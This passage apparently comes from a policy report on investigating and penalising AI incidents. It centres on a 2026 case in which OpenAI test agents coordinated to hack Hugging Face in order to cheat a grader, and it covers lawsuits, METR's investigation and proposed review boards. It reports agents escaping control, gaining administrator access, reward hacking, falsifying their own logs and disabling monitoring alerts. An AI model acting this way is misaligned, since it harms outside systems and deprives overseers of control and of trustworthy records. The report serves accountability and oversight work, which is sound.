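In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the inquiry. According to the complaint, the company answered with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The messages described selected incidents only in general terms, and OpenAI refused to provide details of every incident it knew about.

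The complaint also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing", far more than the handful of incidents that OpenAI or outside researchers have described publicly. The complaint mentions agents that entered foreign government databases containing health information and others that gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems.

The figure of 80 cases is hard to interpret without the details that California says it could not get. Some may have been brief escapes that staff stopped within minutes, and the complaint's introduction does not define a loss of control. But if even ten resembled the July attack, the public record would be badly incomplete. OpenAI's admission of a damaging total complicates the claim that it concealed everything important, although investigators can do much less with a total than with files on all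 80 incidents.

These are allegations in a lawsuit, and OpenAI may have reasons for its redactions, such as protecting customers or legal advice. Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that the news site CyberScoop had asked the company for comment, but the article included no response.

The lawsuit gives California another way to get the evidence, because each side in civil litigation can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. A judge settles disputes over what they must produce. This is slower than a subpoena if the company complies, but may be faster if the company would contest the subpoena for months.

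The total California published could also help the AI Office, which has asked OpenAI how many incidents occurred. If OpenAI gave the office a much lower figure, the company would have to explain the difference or risk a fine for a misleading answer. The two authorities can compare figures only if the law lets them share what they receive or if one of them publishes it.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

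In mid-October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The agency reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models.

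The FTC can use its power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices to compare a company's public promises about safety with what its executives knew at the time. Testimony is well suited to this because executives under oath must explain their own decisions and cannot leave the answer to a legal department. But if the recipient of a subpoena refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it.

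Consumer protection law also limits what the agency will look for. An unsafe test that neither contradicted a public promise nor harmed a consumer may fall outside its inquiry, even if it nearly caused a disaster.

### What the House bill would add

The AI Incident Reporting Act, which is before the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the Secretary of Commerce investigative powers written for AI. The Secretary could inspect records and audit materials, take testimony under oath and require a developer to supply missing documents. Investigators could also work abroad where the law allows. If a developer defied a subpoena, the Secretary could ask the Attorney General to take the developer to court.

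These powers would cover only material relevant to whether a developer complied with the Act, which is mainly about reporting. The Secretary could investigate whether OpenAI should have reported the message board in May, but a company could object to broader questions about whether its tests were safe.

The bill's use restriction covers information "submitted under this section", and the subpoena power is in the same section. A developer could therefore argue that documents it hands over under subpoena have the same protection as a voluntary account of its mistakes. Congress could avoid this problem by limiting the restriction to incident reports.

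| Power | EU AI Office, for general-purpose models | California attorney general | FTC | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Yes, from the developer | Yes | Yes | Yes, to check compliance with the Act |
| Testimony under oath | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Access to test a model | Yes, including weights | Not expressly | Not expressly | Not expressly |
| Entry to premises | No | Not by subpoena | Not by subpoena | Not expressly |
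| If the recipient refuses | The Commission can fine it | A court can order compliance | A court can order compliance | The Attorney General can sue; fines reach $2 million a day |

### Trade secrets and the security of model weights

Developers regard their training methods and test results as trade secrets. EU law does not let them withhold this material from the Commission on that ground, but it does restrict whom the Commission may show it to. The implementing regulation lets the Commission require a company to justify each claim of secrecy and supply a version that others can read. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the document as containing no secrets. When the Commission rejects a claim, the company has a week to object before disclosure.

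This procedure discourages developers from marking every page confidential. It also works better than the redactions California describes, because the Commission sees the full document before deciding what is secret. An American judge can do the same by reading the disputed passages in private.

Model weights need more protection than documents because anyone who steals them can run the model. Each copy sent to a regulator gives thieves another target, and a small public office is unlikely to guard it as well as a large company would. The implementing regulation requires outside experts to have security procedures, and it doesn't require the Commission to take its own copy of the weights. Evaluators could instead work on the developer's computers, and probably should for the most dangerous models.

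If the developer's logs are switched off, the developer might not notice a criminal using an evaluator's stolen password to copy the weights out of its network. The regulation allows the Commission to disable logs only as far as the evaluation requires. The Commission could keep the logs itself during the test and give the developer an alarm that detects large data transfers without revealing the evaluators' prompts.

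### Legal privilege and self-incrimination

Legal privilege protects confidential communication between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. It can also protect work that a lawyer commissions for a lawsuit. A company that investigates an incident with outside lawyers, as OpenAI did after the July attack, can publish its conclusions and still claim that the drafts, interviews and technical findings behind them are privileged.

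Claims of legal privilege do not always succeed. After a 2019 data breach at Capital One, an American bank, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a report that its lawyers had commissioned from a security company. The court found that the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. Privilege also doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a developer can't hide server logs by sending them to a lawyer.

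Legal privilege is narrower in the EU than in the US. In competition cases, the EU's Court of Justice has refused to protect a company's communications with its in-house lawyers, which American courts generally protect. If the same rule applies under the AI Act, the Commission could demand emails with in-house lawyers that California cannot. An American developer would resist, partly because most US courts hold that a company loses privilege when it voluntarily shares protected material with a government. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, submitting information in a report to the Secretary of Commerce would not waive privilege.

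Another objection is that the state should not force people to help prove a case against themselves. In the United States, only individuals can rely on the right against self-incrimination. A company must produce its records even if they incriminate it, but an executive facing an FTC interview could refuse to answer if the answer might lead to criminal charges. Prosecutors can offer immunity, but they may then be unable to win a later case against that person.

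Companies have limited protection against self-incrimination in the EU. In *Orkem*, a 1989 competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission can demand facts and documents but cannot force a company to admit a breach. On that basis, the Commission could ask OpenAI how many times its agents escaped and what its staff did next, but could not require the company to state that its risk assessment broke the law.

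### Records held in another country

Most leading developers and their records are outside the EU. Article 91 of the EU AI Act makes no exception for documents stored abroad, and a developer can answer through the representative that the Act requires it to appoint in the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic have strong reasons to cooperate because they sell to European customers and could lose access to the market.

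The Chinese companies that Virkkunen mentioned may be unable to comply even if they want to. China's Data Security Law prohibits organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without government approval. The Commission is an administrative regulator, so a company could argue that the ban does not apply, but few would risk making that argument to their own government. The Commission can fine a company that does not provide the records, but collecting the fine will be difficult if the company has no assets in Europe and only publishes its weights for download.

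American courts face the same conflict in reverse. After weighing the interests of both governments, they can order a company to produce records held in another country even when that country's law forbids it. This gives US investigators considerable power over companies that do business in the United States, but the company must then break one country's law or the other's. Inspections agreed by treaty could avoid this conflict, but no such treaty exists for AI yet.

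Testing can sometimes replace the missing records. If a Chinese developer has published its model's weights, the AI Office can download and evaluate them without anyone's permission. It would learn what the model can do, but not what happened when the developer tested it.

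## Finding the cause of an AI incident, and who should do it

To explain an incident, someone has to work out from documents, testimony and access to the model which technical, organisational and contextual factors led to it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes this kind of analysis as still at an early stage in AI safety.

Engineers in older industries often use a fault tree to investigate an accident. They put the accident at the top, list the conditions that had to hold together for it to happen, and then ask what produced each one. In July, OpenAI's agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. This required four conditions: the agents had a reason to look outside their test, they had a route to the internet, Hugging Face's systems had a weakness, and nobody at OpenAI stopped the agents in time. Removing any one of them would probably have prevented the attack.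 Each condition also had its own causes. For example, the agents were still running partly because the people who handled the outage of 4 July did not know about the message board.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit, told a House committee in December that such incidents "trace back to human decisions" (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). People built the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs. Human decisions account for most of the causes, but they don't explain why the agents attacked another company instead of giving up.

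Language models can now suggest causes from written incident reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a 2024 demonstration that did this using fault trees. But the reports often contain too little detail for this. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) notes that general incident databases rarely record how an agent failed. Its catalogue labels the mechanism and outcome of 487 events and marks what is missing. Agents built on generative models took some action in 336 of these events, and 81 of those 336 caused actual harm. This 24% share depends on what people chose to disclose, so it doesn't measure the risk of using an agent.

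### The evidence investigators need

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, divide the causes of an agent incident into three kinds: factors in the system, such as its training data; factors in its circumstances, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a web page; and errors in how the agent handled its task, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell them apart, an investigator needs activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the agent's tools. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and the organisations that deploy agents keep this material and provide it on request.

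An investigator who wants to explain the company's decisions as well as the agent's needs more than that.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | What the agent did, and in what order | Parts are missing, or the agent altered them |
| The exact model version | Whether the behaviour came from this model or from something around it | The developer has updated, withdrawn or deleted it |
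| Instructions and settings | What people asked for, and which safeguards were off | Other agents or web pages gave the agent new instructions later |
| Tools and permissions | What the agent could reach | An outside service kept no records |
| Written reasoning | Why the agent seems to have acted | The text leaves out what really influenced the agent |
| Staff messages and interviews | What people knew and decided | Lawyers withhold them, or nobody wrote the decision down |
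| Repeat runs | Whether the behaviour recurs, and what prevents it | The behaviour is rare, or nobody can recreate the conditions |

A model's written reasoning is easy to trust too much because it reads like an explanation. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic slipped hints into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to choose its answer, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only a quarter of the time. An investigator should therefore check what an agent wrote against what it did.

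Repeat runs are a stronger test of a suspected cause because an investigator can change one condition at a time and see whether the behaviour disappears. But they need a lot of computing power. If an agent attacks an outside system in one of every 1,000 runs, an investigator who repeats the test 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no attack. It takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The July attack would be even harder to reproduce because hundreds of agents cooperated in it, and nobody could ethically repeat it against a real company. Investigators could build a copy of the target, but agents that recognised the copy might behave differently.

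### Keeping the evidence intact

A developer's first instinct after an incident is to fix the system, which can destroy the evidence. For high-risk systems, a paragraph in Article 73 of the EU AI Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the developer to tell the authorities first. It doesn't require the developer to wait for an answer or keep an unaltered copy of the system, and it doesn't cover general-purpose models.

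A duty to save a copy first would serve investigators better and would not delay an urgent repair by much. The kill switch bill announced by Rep. Ted Lieu's office includes such a rule.

Human decisions can be harder to recover than machine records. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 Max 9 in flight. Investigators found that factory workers had removed the panel and refitted it without the bolts that held it in place, but Boeing had no paperwork for the removal, and its security cameras had recorded over the footage. An AI company would have a similar gap if someone decided in a conversation to restart a test and never wrote the decision down.

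### What METR was allowed to investigate

Most of these problems came up in the outside investigation of the July attack. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee contracted to METR examine the agents' behaviour. They spent six days in OpenAI's offices over three visits. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

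The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed. Everything else was out of scope, including how well the safeguards worked, how far the break-in reached, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. The investigators therefore studied one branch of the fault tree, the agents' reasons for attacking, and left most of OpenAI's decisions to the company's own report.

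OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. These excluded the message boards that agents had used during training since May and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. METR also did not assess whether agents had used the same board to attack anyone else. Johnson (2026) reports in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* that OpenAI confirmed in September that in June its agents had also breached a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency. OpenAI had learned of that breach only in August.

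### How the team worked

OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, with their unedited reasoning. The investigators also interviewed nine researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the research model that made up about 95% of the attackers. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model and blocked its own researchers from using it too. This secured a dangerous model and apparently preserved its weights, but it also ruled out repeat runs.

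The original plan was for a two-day visit. For the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out that this left gaps, OpenAI ran a simpler, broader search and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. METR says the later visits substantially deepened its understanding. Nothing in the agreement would have stopped OpenAI from holding to the original two days, and the public would then have a much less detailed account.

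Many transcripts were too long to read in full, so the team had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol search them and write up what they found, then checked samples by hand. To test whether the data was complete, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

### What it found about the agents

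Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon divided up the work. One agent became the main coordinator and, while active, sent an estimated 10% of all assignments. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others.

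The agents were all trying to get a passing score on tasks they could not solve. ExploitGym, the hacking test OpenAI was using, asks an agent to attack a program through one specified flaw. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be attacked that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They turned to Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the automatic grader worked, and stealing correct answers seems to have been a lesser goal.

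Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Even so, of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined. METR attributes this to a belief that the attack would help the whole group and to a general inclination to help other agents. One researcher pointed out that the agents' training had taught them to cooperate in certain situations, but the team had agreed not to investigate training. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*.

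The finding about the agents' motives is based largely on their own written reasoning. Their actions also support it, since most of the projects on the board before the attack concerned the grader. The finding that agents joined in to help their peers is less certain, because few of their actions would show whether they had that motive or were simply following instructions on the board.

The agents also falsified records of their own actions, and at least 96 transcripts contained false entries. The ones investigators found were small, obvious tests, and wherever an agent explained its purpose, its stated aim was to fool the automatic grader, not people. Even so, future investigators can't treat an agent's log as neutral evidence if the agent can write to it.

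### The limits METR declared

METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler falsifications. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored their messages, so they could have changed or deleted some. The team thought this unlikely because it saw several failed attempts to delete messages and no successful one. It also never learned why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

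A bigger weakness was the team's reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol for analysis, since the same model was behind about 5% of the attackers. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised an attacker's plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. When the investigators asked another agent to review that summary, it suggested that the summary might have made the act sound too serious. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. A second team could reduce this risk by repeating the analysis with another company's model.

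OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, and the investigators had to paraphrase the rest. According to the published text, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. This assurance is useful, but readers have to take it on trust.

METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that it worried a harsh account would discourage them from inviting outsiders in again. It wrote that these concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. An accident board with a legal right to evidence would not have to worry about losing access. The same LessWrong commenter asked for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", and for a law to impose them if companies would not agree.

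A full investigation would also examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that such an investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower first inquiry could give the public the basic facts sooner. The July investigation was the narrower kind. Without an account of the training, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the next model will have the same tendency.

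### How aviation keeps cause apart from blame

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates US air crashes but does not penalize anyone. It has the legal right, which METR lacked, to subpoena evidence, set its own scope and publish its own conclusions about the cause. Regulators and companies may reject its recommendations.

US law bars the use of any part of a National Transportation Safety Board accident report in a civil action for damages, so that the board can state a cause without deciding who pays. The rule covers the board's conclusions, but the facts its investigators collect remain available to both sides. The board publishes many of those facts, including interview transcripts. The rule also applies only to suits for damages, so a similar rule for AI might not stop a state from citing the report in a case like California's, which seeks an injunction and civil penalties.

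The US National Transportation Safety Board relies heavily on the companies it investigates. Airlines and manufacturers can join an inquiry as parties and lend their engineers, but they cannot send lawyers or insurers or release findings without permission. In June 2024, after Boeing discussed the investigation of the 737 panel blowout with journalists, the board cut off the company's access to information from the investigation. A company without this access cannot help its engineers understand the accident, so the rule has some force without a fine.

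### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried to apply this model to computing. In 2022, the Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board under an order from President Biden. Officials and industry experts served on it part-time. At a Senate hearing, the security executive Tarah Wheeler said the board "should be a critical line in our defenses" against Chinese and Russian government attacks.

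The board completed three reviews. The first covered a flaw in Log4j, a widely used software library, and the second covered the hacking group Lapsus$. The third examined how Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft's email service in 2023 and read the mail of senior US officials. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that the company's security culture needed an overhaul.

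The Microsoft review shows how an outside investigator can help get a company's mistaken explanation corrected. In September 2023, Microsoft published a probable explanation of how the hackers obtained a key that let them into the accounts. By November, it had admitted to the board that this explanation was inaccurate, but it corrected the public version only in March 2024, after the board repeatedly asked about it. Without the board, customers might have continued to rely on the mistaken explanation.

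The board had no subpoena power, so it depended on Microsoft's cooperation. A company with more to hide could have refused. Some members also worked for competitors or suppliers of the companies under review and had to step aside from certain cases.

In January 2025, the new administration dismissed all the board's members. They never finished investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies. Because the board existed under an executive order, the department could remove its members without asking Congress. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face eighteen months later, the federal government had no working body to review the attack.

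### Two bills for a new board

Democratic Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. According to Johnson, the president would appoint the board's five members and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses. It would employ engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts, and would coordinate with the Secretary of Commerce. Its reviews would be independent of enforcement and would not assign legal fault or liability.

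The bill would correct the earlier board's main weaknesses. A statute is harder to undo than an executive order, and permanent technical staff could do work that part-time members could not. But fixed terms offer only limited security. President Trump removed the vice chair of the National Transportation Safety Board in May 2025, before the vice chair's term ended.

The board's scope is less satisfactory. It would review hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. The attack on Hugging Face that prompted the bill might not qualify on those grounds, because the company is private and its platform may not count as critical infrastructure. The board could also examine hacks that were "narrowly averted" and weaknesses in the AI supply chain, which probably includes Hugging Face because developers get their models there. The board would have no obvious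 role if a medical chatbot gave fatal advice.

A second, bipartisan bill followed in November, amid a series of technology outages. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported it on 18 November. Lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for AI agents used by the federal government and closer coordination between technology providers and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the main US civilian agency for computer security. A board that handled outages as well as AI would be busier and could keep its staff in practice between AI incidents. The earlier board's record suggests that the new one will need subpoena powers, full-time investigators and a basis in statute. Without these, a company could refuse to cooperate and a later administration could close the board.

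The November bill has a better chance of passing than Markey's because it has backing from both parties. But either bill will have to be reintroduced if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

| Investigator | What it can investigate | Power to compel evidence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, in July's case | Seven questions agreed with OpenAI | None | Published its findings in August |
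| National Transportation Safety Board | Transport accidents | Subpoenas | Permanent agency |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Significant cyber incidents | None | No members since January 2025 |
| Markey's proposed board | AI agents' hacks of federal systems or critical infrastructure, near misses, supply chain weaknesses | Subpoenas | Senate bill |

### Whether the separation would work for AI

As in aviation, the case for separating cause-finding from enforcement is that witnesses speak more freely and investigators can criticise the regulator. If the AI Office ran the only investigation after failing to act on a warning, it would be investigating itself. Markey's bill addresses this by including gaps in federal oversight among the subjects for review.

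AI has far fewer independent experts than aviation. Many of the people who can interpret an agent's transcripts work for a developer, have worked for one, or hope to. Two separate bodies would compete for the same small group, and each would need costly computing. A public board would have to pay for that itself, because it could hardly accept free use of a model, as METR did, from a company under investigation. It could borrow engineers from developers, as the aviation board does, as long as its own staff wrote the conclusions. Smaller countries may be able to support only one shared investigative team.

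The developer also holds nearly all the evidence. Crash investigators can usually recover an aircraft's wreckage and flight recorders, and the law specifies what the recorders must capture. No law sets equivalent recording requirements for AI agents. A subpoena helps only if the records exist and the investigator knows to ask for them. Regulators could require developers to send agents' logs to separate storage that the agents cannot access or change, and to keep them for a minimum period. This would help these investigations more than another power to demand documents.

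Lawsuits and criminal cases will often run alongside the search for a cause. California sued OpenAI four months after the attack, while a thorough air accident investigation commonly takes a year or more. Sharing evidence is easier for AI than for aviation, because logs and model weights can be copied and each body can examine an identical set. After a plane crash, investigators and police have to agree on who handles the wreckage first.

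Interviews are the main difficulty, because a prosecutor can use a witness's earlier statements. A rule that only keeps the board's conclusions out of damages suits would not reassure the engineer who saw the message board in May and wonders who will read the transcript. Congress would have to protect the statements themselves, much as some laws protect a first incident report, and leave prosecutors free to question the same people separately. A victim might then be unable to use the most candid account of what went wrong.

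Prosecutors and accident investigators also ask different questions. The main US hacking law requires intent to gain unauthorised access, and in many of the reported cases no human told the agents to break in, as Johnson notes. A criminal inquiry could correctly end without charges and leave the causes unexplained. When an air accident looks like a deliberate crime, the safety board hands the lead to the FBI. An AI board could do the same, but only when a person, rather than the AI agent, appears to have intended the crime. If the agent's apparent intent were enough, the board would lose the cases it was created to investigate.

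Regulators should not have to wait for the board to finish its investigation. Developers replace their models within months, so a complete explanation that arrives after two years may describe a system nobody uses. The board could publish the basic sequence of events within weeks and send urgent recommendations as soon as it found a danger that other developers might share. The regulator could act on those facts at once, while the board kept looking for causes in training and management.

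## Orders, fines and lawsuits

As of 5 December 2026, no authority appears to have fined a frontier developer under a law written specifically for AI. The EU has only requested information, and California has sued OpenAI under laws that apply to every business.

Data protection authorities have fined OpenAI for failures that included not reporting data breaches as required. South Korea fined it 3.6 million won (about $3,000) in 2023 for failing to report a data leak within 24 hours. Italy fined it €15 million in December 2024, partly for not notifying the Italian authority of a breach. OpenAI challenged the Italian fine in court.

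Sanctions range from promises that a company makes voluntarily to court orders that it must obey.

### Binding commitments

During a structured dialogue with the European Commission under Article 93 of the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk can offer to adopt safety measures. The Commission can then make these commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The developer avoids a finding that it broke the law, and the Commission gets changes sooner than it would after a long dispute.

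When a company settles a case by making commitments, someone needs to check that it keeps them. In 2009, Microsoft settled an EU competition case by promising to offer Windows users a choice of web browsers. The choice screen later disappeared from many new computers for 14 months, and the European Commission did not notice because it was relying on Microsoft's own compliance reports. It fined the company €561 million in 2013. A promise to isolate AI agents during tests would be harder to check, because customers and competitors cannot see the tests.

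OpenAI made binding commitments in California when Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared its restructuring in 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. The commitments require an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. The committee did not prevent the July attack, but its records could show whether anyone reviewed the tests beforehand.

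### Corrective orders

The AI Office does not need a court's permission to order a developer to fix, restrict or withdraw a model, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. National authorities have similar powers over AI systems.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, a U.S. House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce issue corrective orders to enforce the reporting duty, but not to make a company rebuild an unsafe test environment.

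The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would let the Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could also cover later versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. Unlike an EU withdrawal from the market, it could apply to an unreleased research model.

### Maximum penalties

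| Law or bill | Breach | Maximum penalty | Who imposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 99 | Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | National authorities, or the AI Office for systems it supervises |
| AI Act, Article 99 | Most duties for high-risk systems, and transparency duties | €15 million or 3% | Same |
| AI Act, Article 99 | Misleading answers to national authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | Same |
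| AI Act, Article 101 | Any breach by the developer of a general-purpose model, including a late incident report or a refused request for information | €15 million or 3% | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | Late or missing reports, false statements, or breaking the developer's own safety framework | $1 million per violation | Court, if the attorney general sues |
| New York RAISE Act | Breach of the Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Court, if the attorney general sues |
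| FRONTIER Act | Breach of reporting and transparency duties | $1 million per violation per day | Court, if the federal or a participating state attorney general sues |
| FRONTIER Act | Defying an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison if wilful | Court |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Breach of the Act | $2 million per violation per day | Secretary of Commerce |

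The EU percentages apply to turnover in the preceding financial year. The maximum fine is the higher of the fixed sum and the percentage of turnover, except for small companies fined under Article 99, for which it is the lower.

As adopted in 2024, Article 99 does not list the duty to report incidents under Article 73 among those that carry a 3% fine. Member states must still set penalties for breaking Article 73, but the maximum fine for the same late report could differ between countries. An authority could instead argue that a late report shows a failure of the company's quality management, which is on the list and must include a procedure for reporting incidents.

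SB 53's penalty applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report critical safety incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to report.

### The cost of one late report

Suppose a developer with €20 billion in annual turnover does not report an incident that all of these laws cover, and so avoids €20 million in repairs and lost sales. If the authorities discover the incident, they do so 30 days after the reporting deadline and impose the maximum fine. For simplicity, one euro equals one dollar.

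A company that cares only about money will report an incident if the chance of detection is greater than the gain from silence divided by the fine. Under Article 101, a company with a turnover of €20 billion would face a fine of 3%, or €600 million. If silence gained it €20 million, it would report when the chance of detection was above about 3%.

| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Chance of detection needed |
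|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 101 | €600 million | 3% |
| AI Act, Article 99, if the 3% tier applies | €600 million | 3% |
| SB 53 | $1 million | Even certain detection is not enough |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | Even certain detection is not enough |
| FRONTIER Act | $30 million | 67% |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | $60 million | 33% |

The state penalties are too small to influence this company's decision. It earns $1 million in about 26 minutes.

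The federal bills' daily penalties grow with the delay. If a company failed to report for a year, the maximum would be $365 million under the FRONTIER Act and $730 million under the AI Incident Reporting Act, and the chance of detection needed to deter this would fall to 5.5% and 2.7%. Daily penalties also give a company that has missed its deadline a reason to report quickly. SB 53 doesn't treat each day as a separate violation, so the penalty for one missing report can't exceed $1 million. Within that limit, a court could fine a longer delay more heavily because the penalty depends on severity.

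### How a developer can appeal

A company has about two months to challenge a Commission fine in the EU's General Court, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Article 101 lets the judges cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The decision stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it. Companies challenge fines from national authorities in national courts.

These appeals can last longer than an AI model stays in use. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its market power. The General Court annulled the fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2024.

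In California and New York, the attorney general must persuade a judge before a developer owes a penalty. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the Secretary of Commerce would impose the penalty after giving the developer notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The bill sets out no appeal route, so a developer would probably challenge a penalty by suing under the general law on federal agencies. It could also claim a right to a jury, citing *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that the US securities regulator could not impose penalties for fraud through its own hearings. That argument would be weaker here because a missed report looks less like the kind of claim that juries traditionally decided.

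The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure because its emergency orders could stop a company's main business. The Secretary could issue a provisional order before a hearing, but would normally have to give the developer a chance to fix the problem first. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show the developer the evidence and prove that it was adequate.

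A provisional order would last at most 45 days. During that time, a court could review it only if the developer claimed that the law or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. A developer could challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, but the order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it.

Forty-five days without ordinary court review is a long time for a product with millions of users. But the hearing, the disclosure of evidence and the expiry date would improve on the export control letter that took two Anthropic models offline in June. The bill would also prohibit the government from using any other law to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might get around this by giving a different reason, such as espionage.

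### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it oversees, in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was the foreseeable result of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper supervision.

The state alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by putting infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. It also alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading users and the public. According to the complaint, OpenAI gave assurances about secure test environments and constant monitoring while it failed to follow its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

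The state cites OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control as evidence that the danger continues. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. In some cases, the agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses. The complaint also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

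California is suing OpenAI for an injunction, an order to end the alleged public nuisance, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. It also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices challenged in the suit. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state is also seeking damages, but the complaint's title lists only the nuisance order, an injunction, civil penalties and "other equitable relief".

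OpenAI responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out" one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. He said the company would continue to work with Bonta's office. Anthropic's models also broke into other companies' systems. That is a reason for rules that cover the whole industry, but it doesn't rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its own tests.

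Bonta repeated the accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so OpenAI's answer is due in mid-December at the earliest.

### Why California used general laws

The complaint's title cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but neither the title nor the introduction mentions SB 53. SB 53 could still come up, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice.

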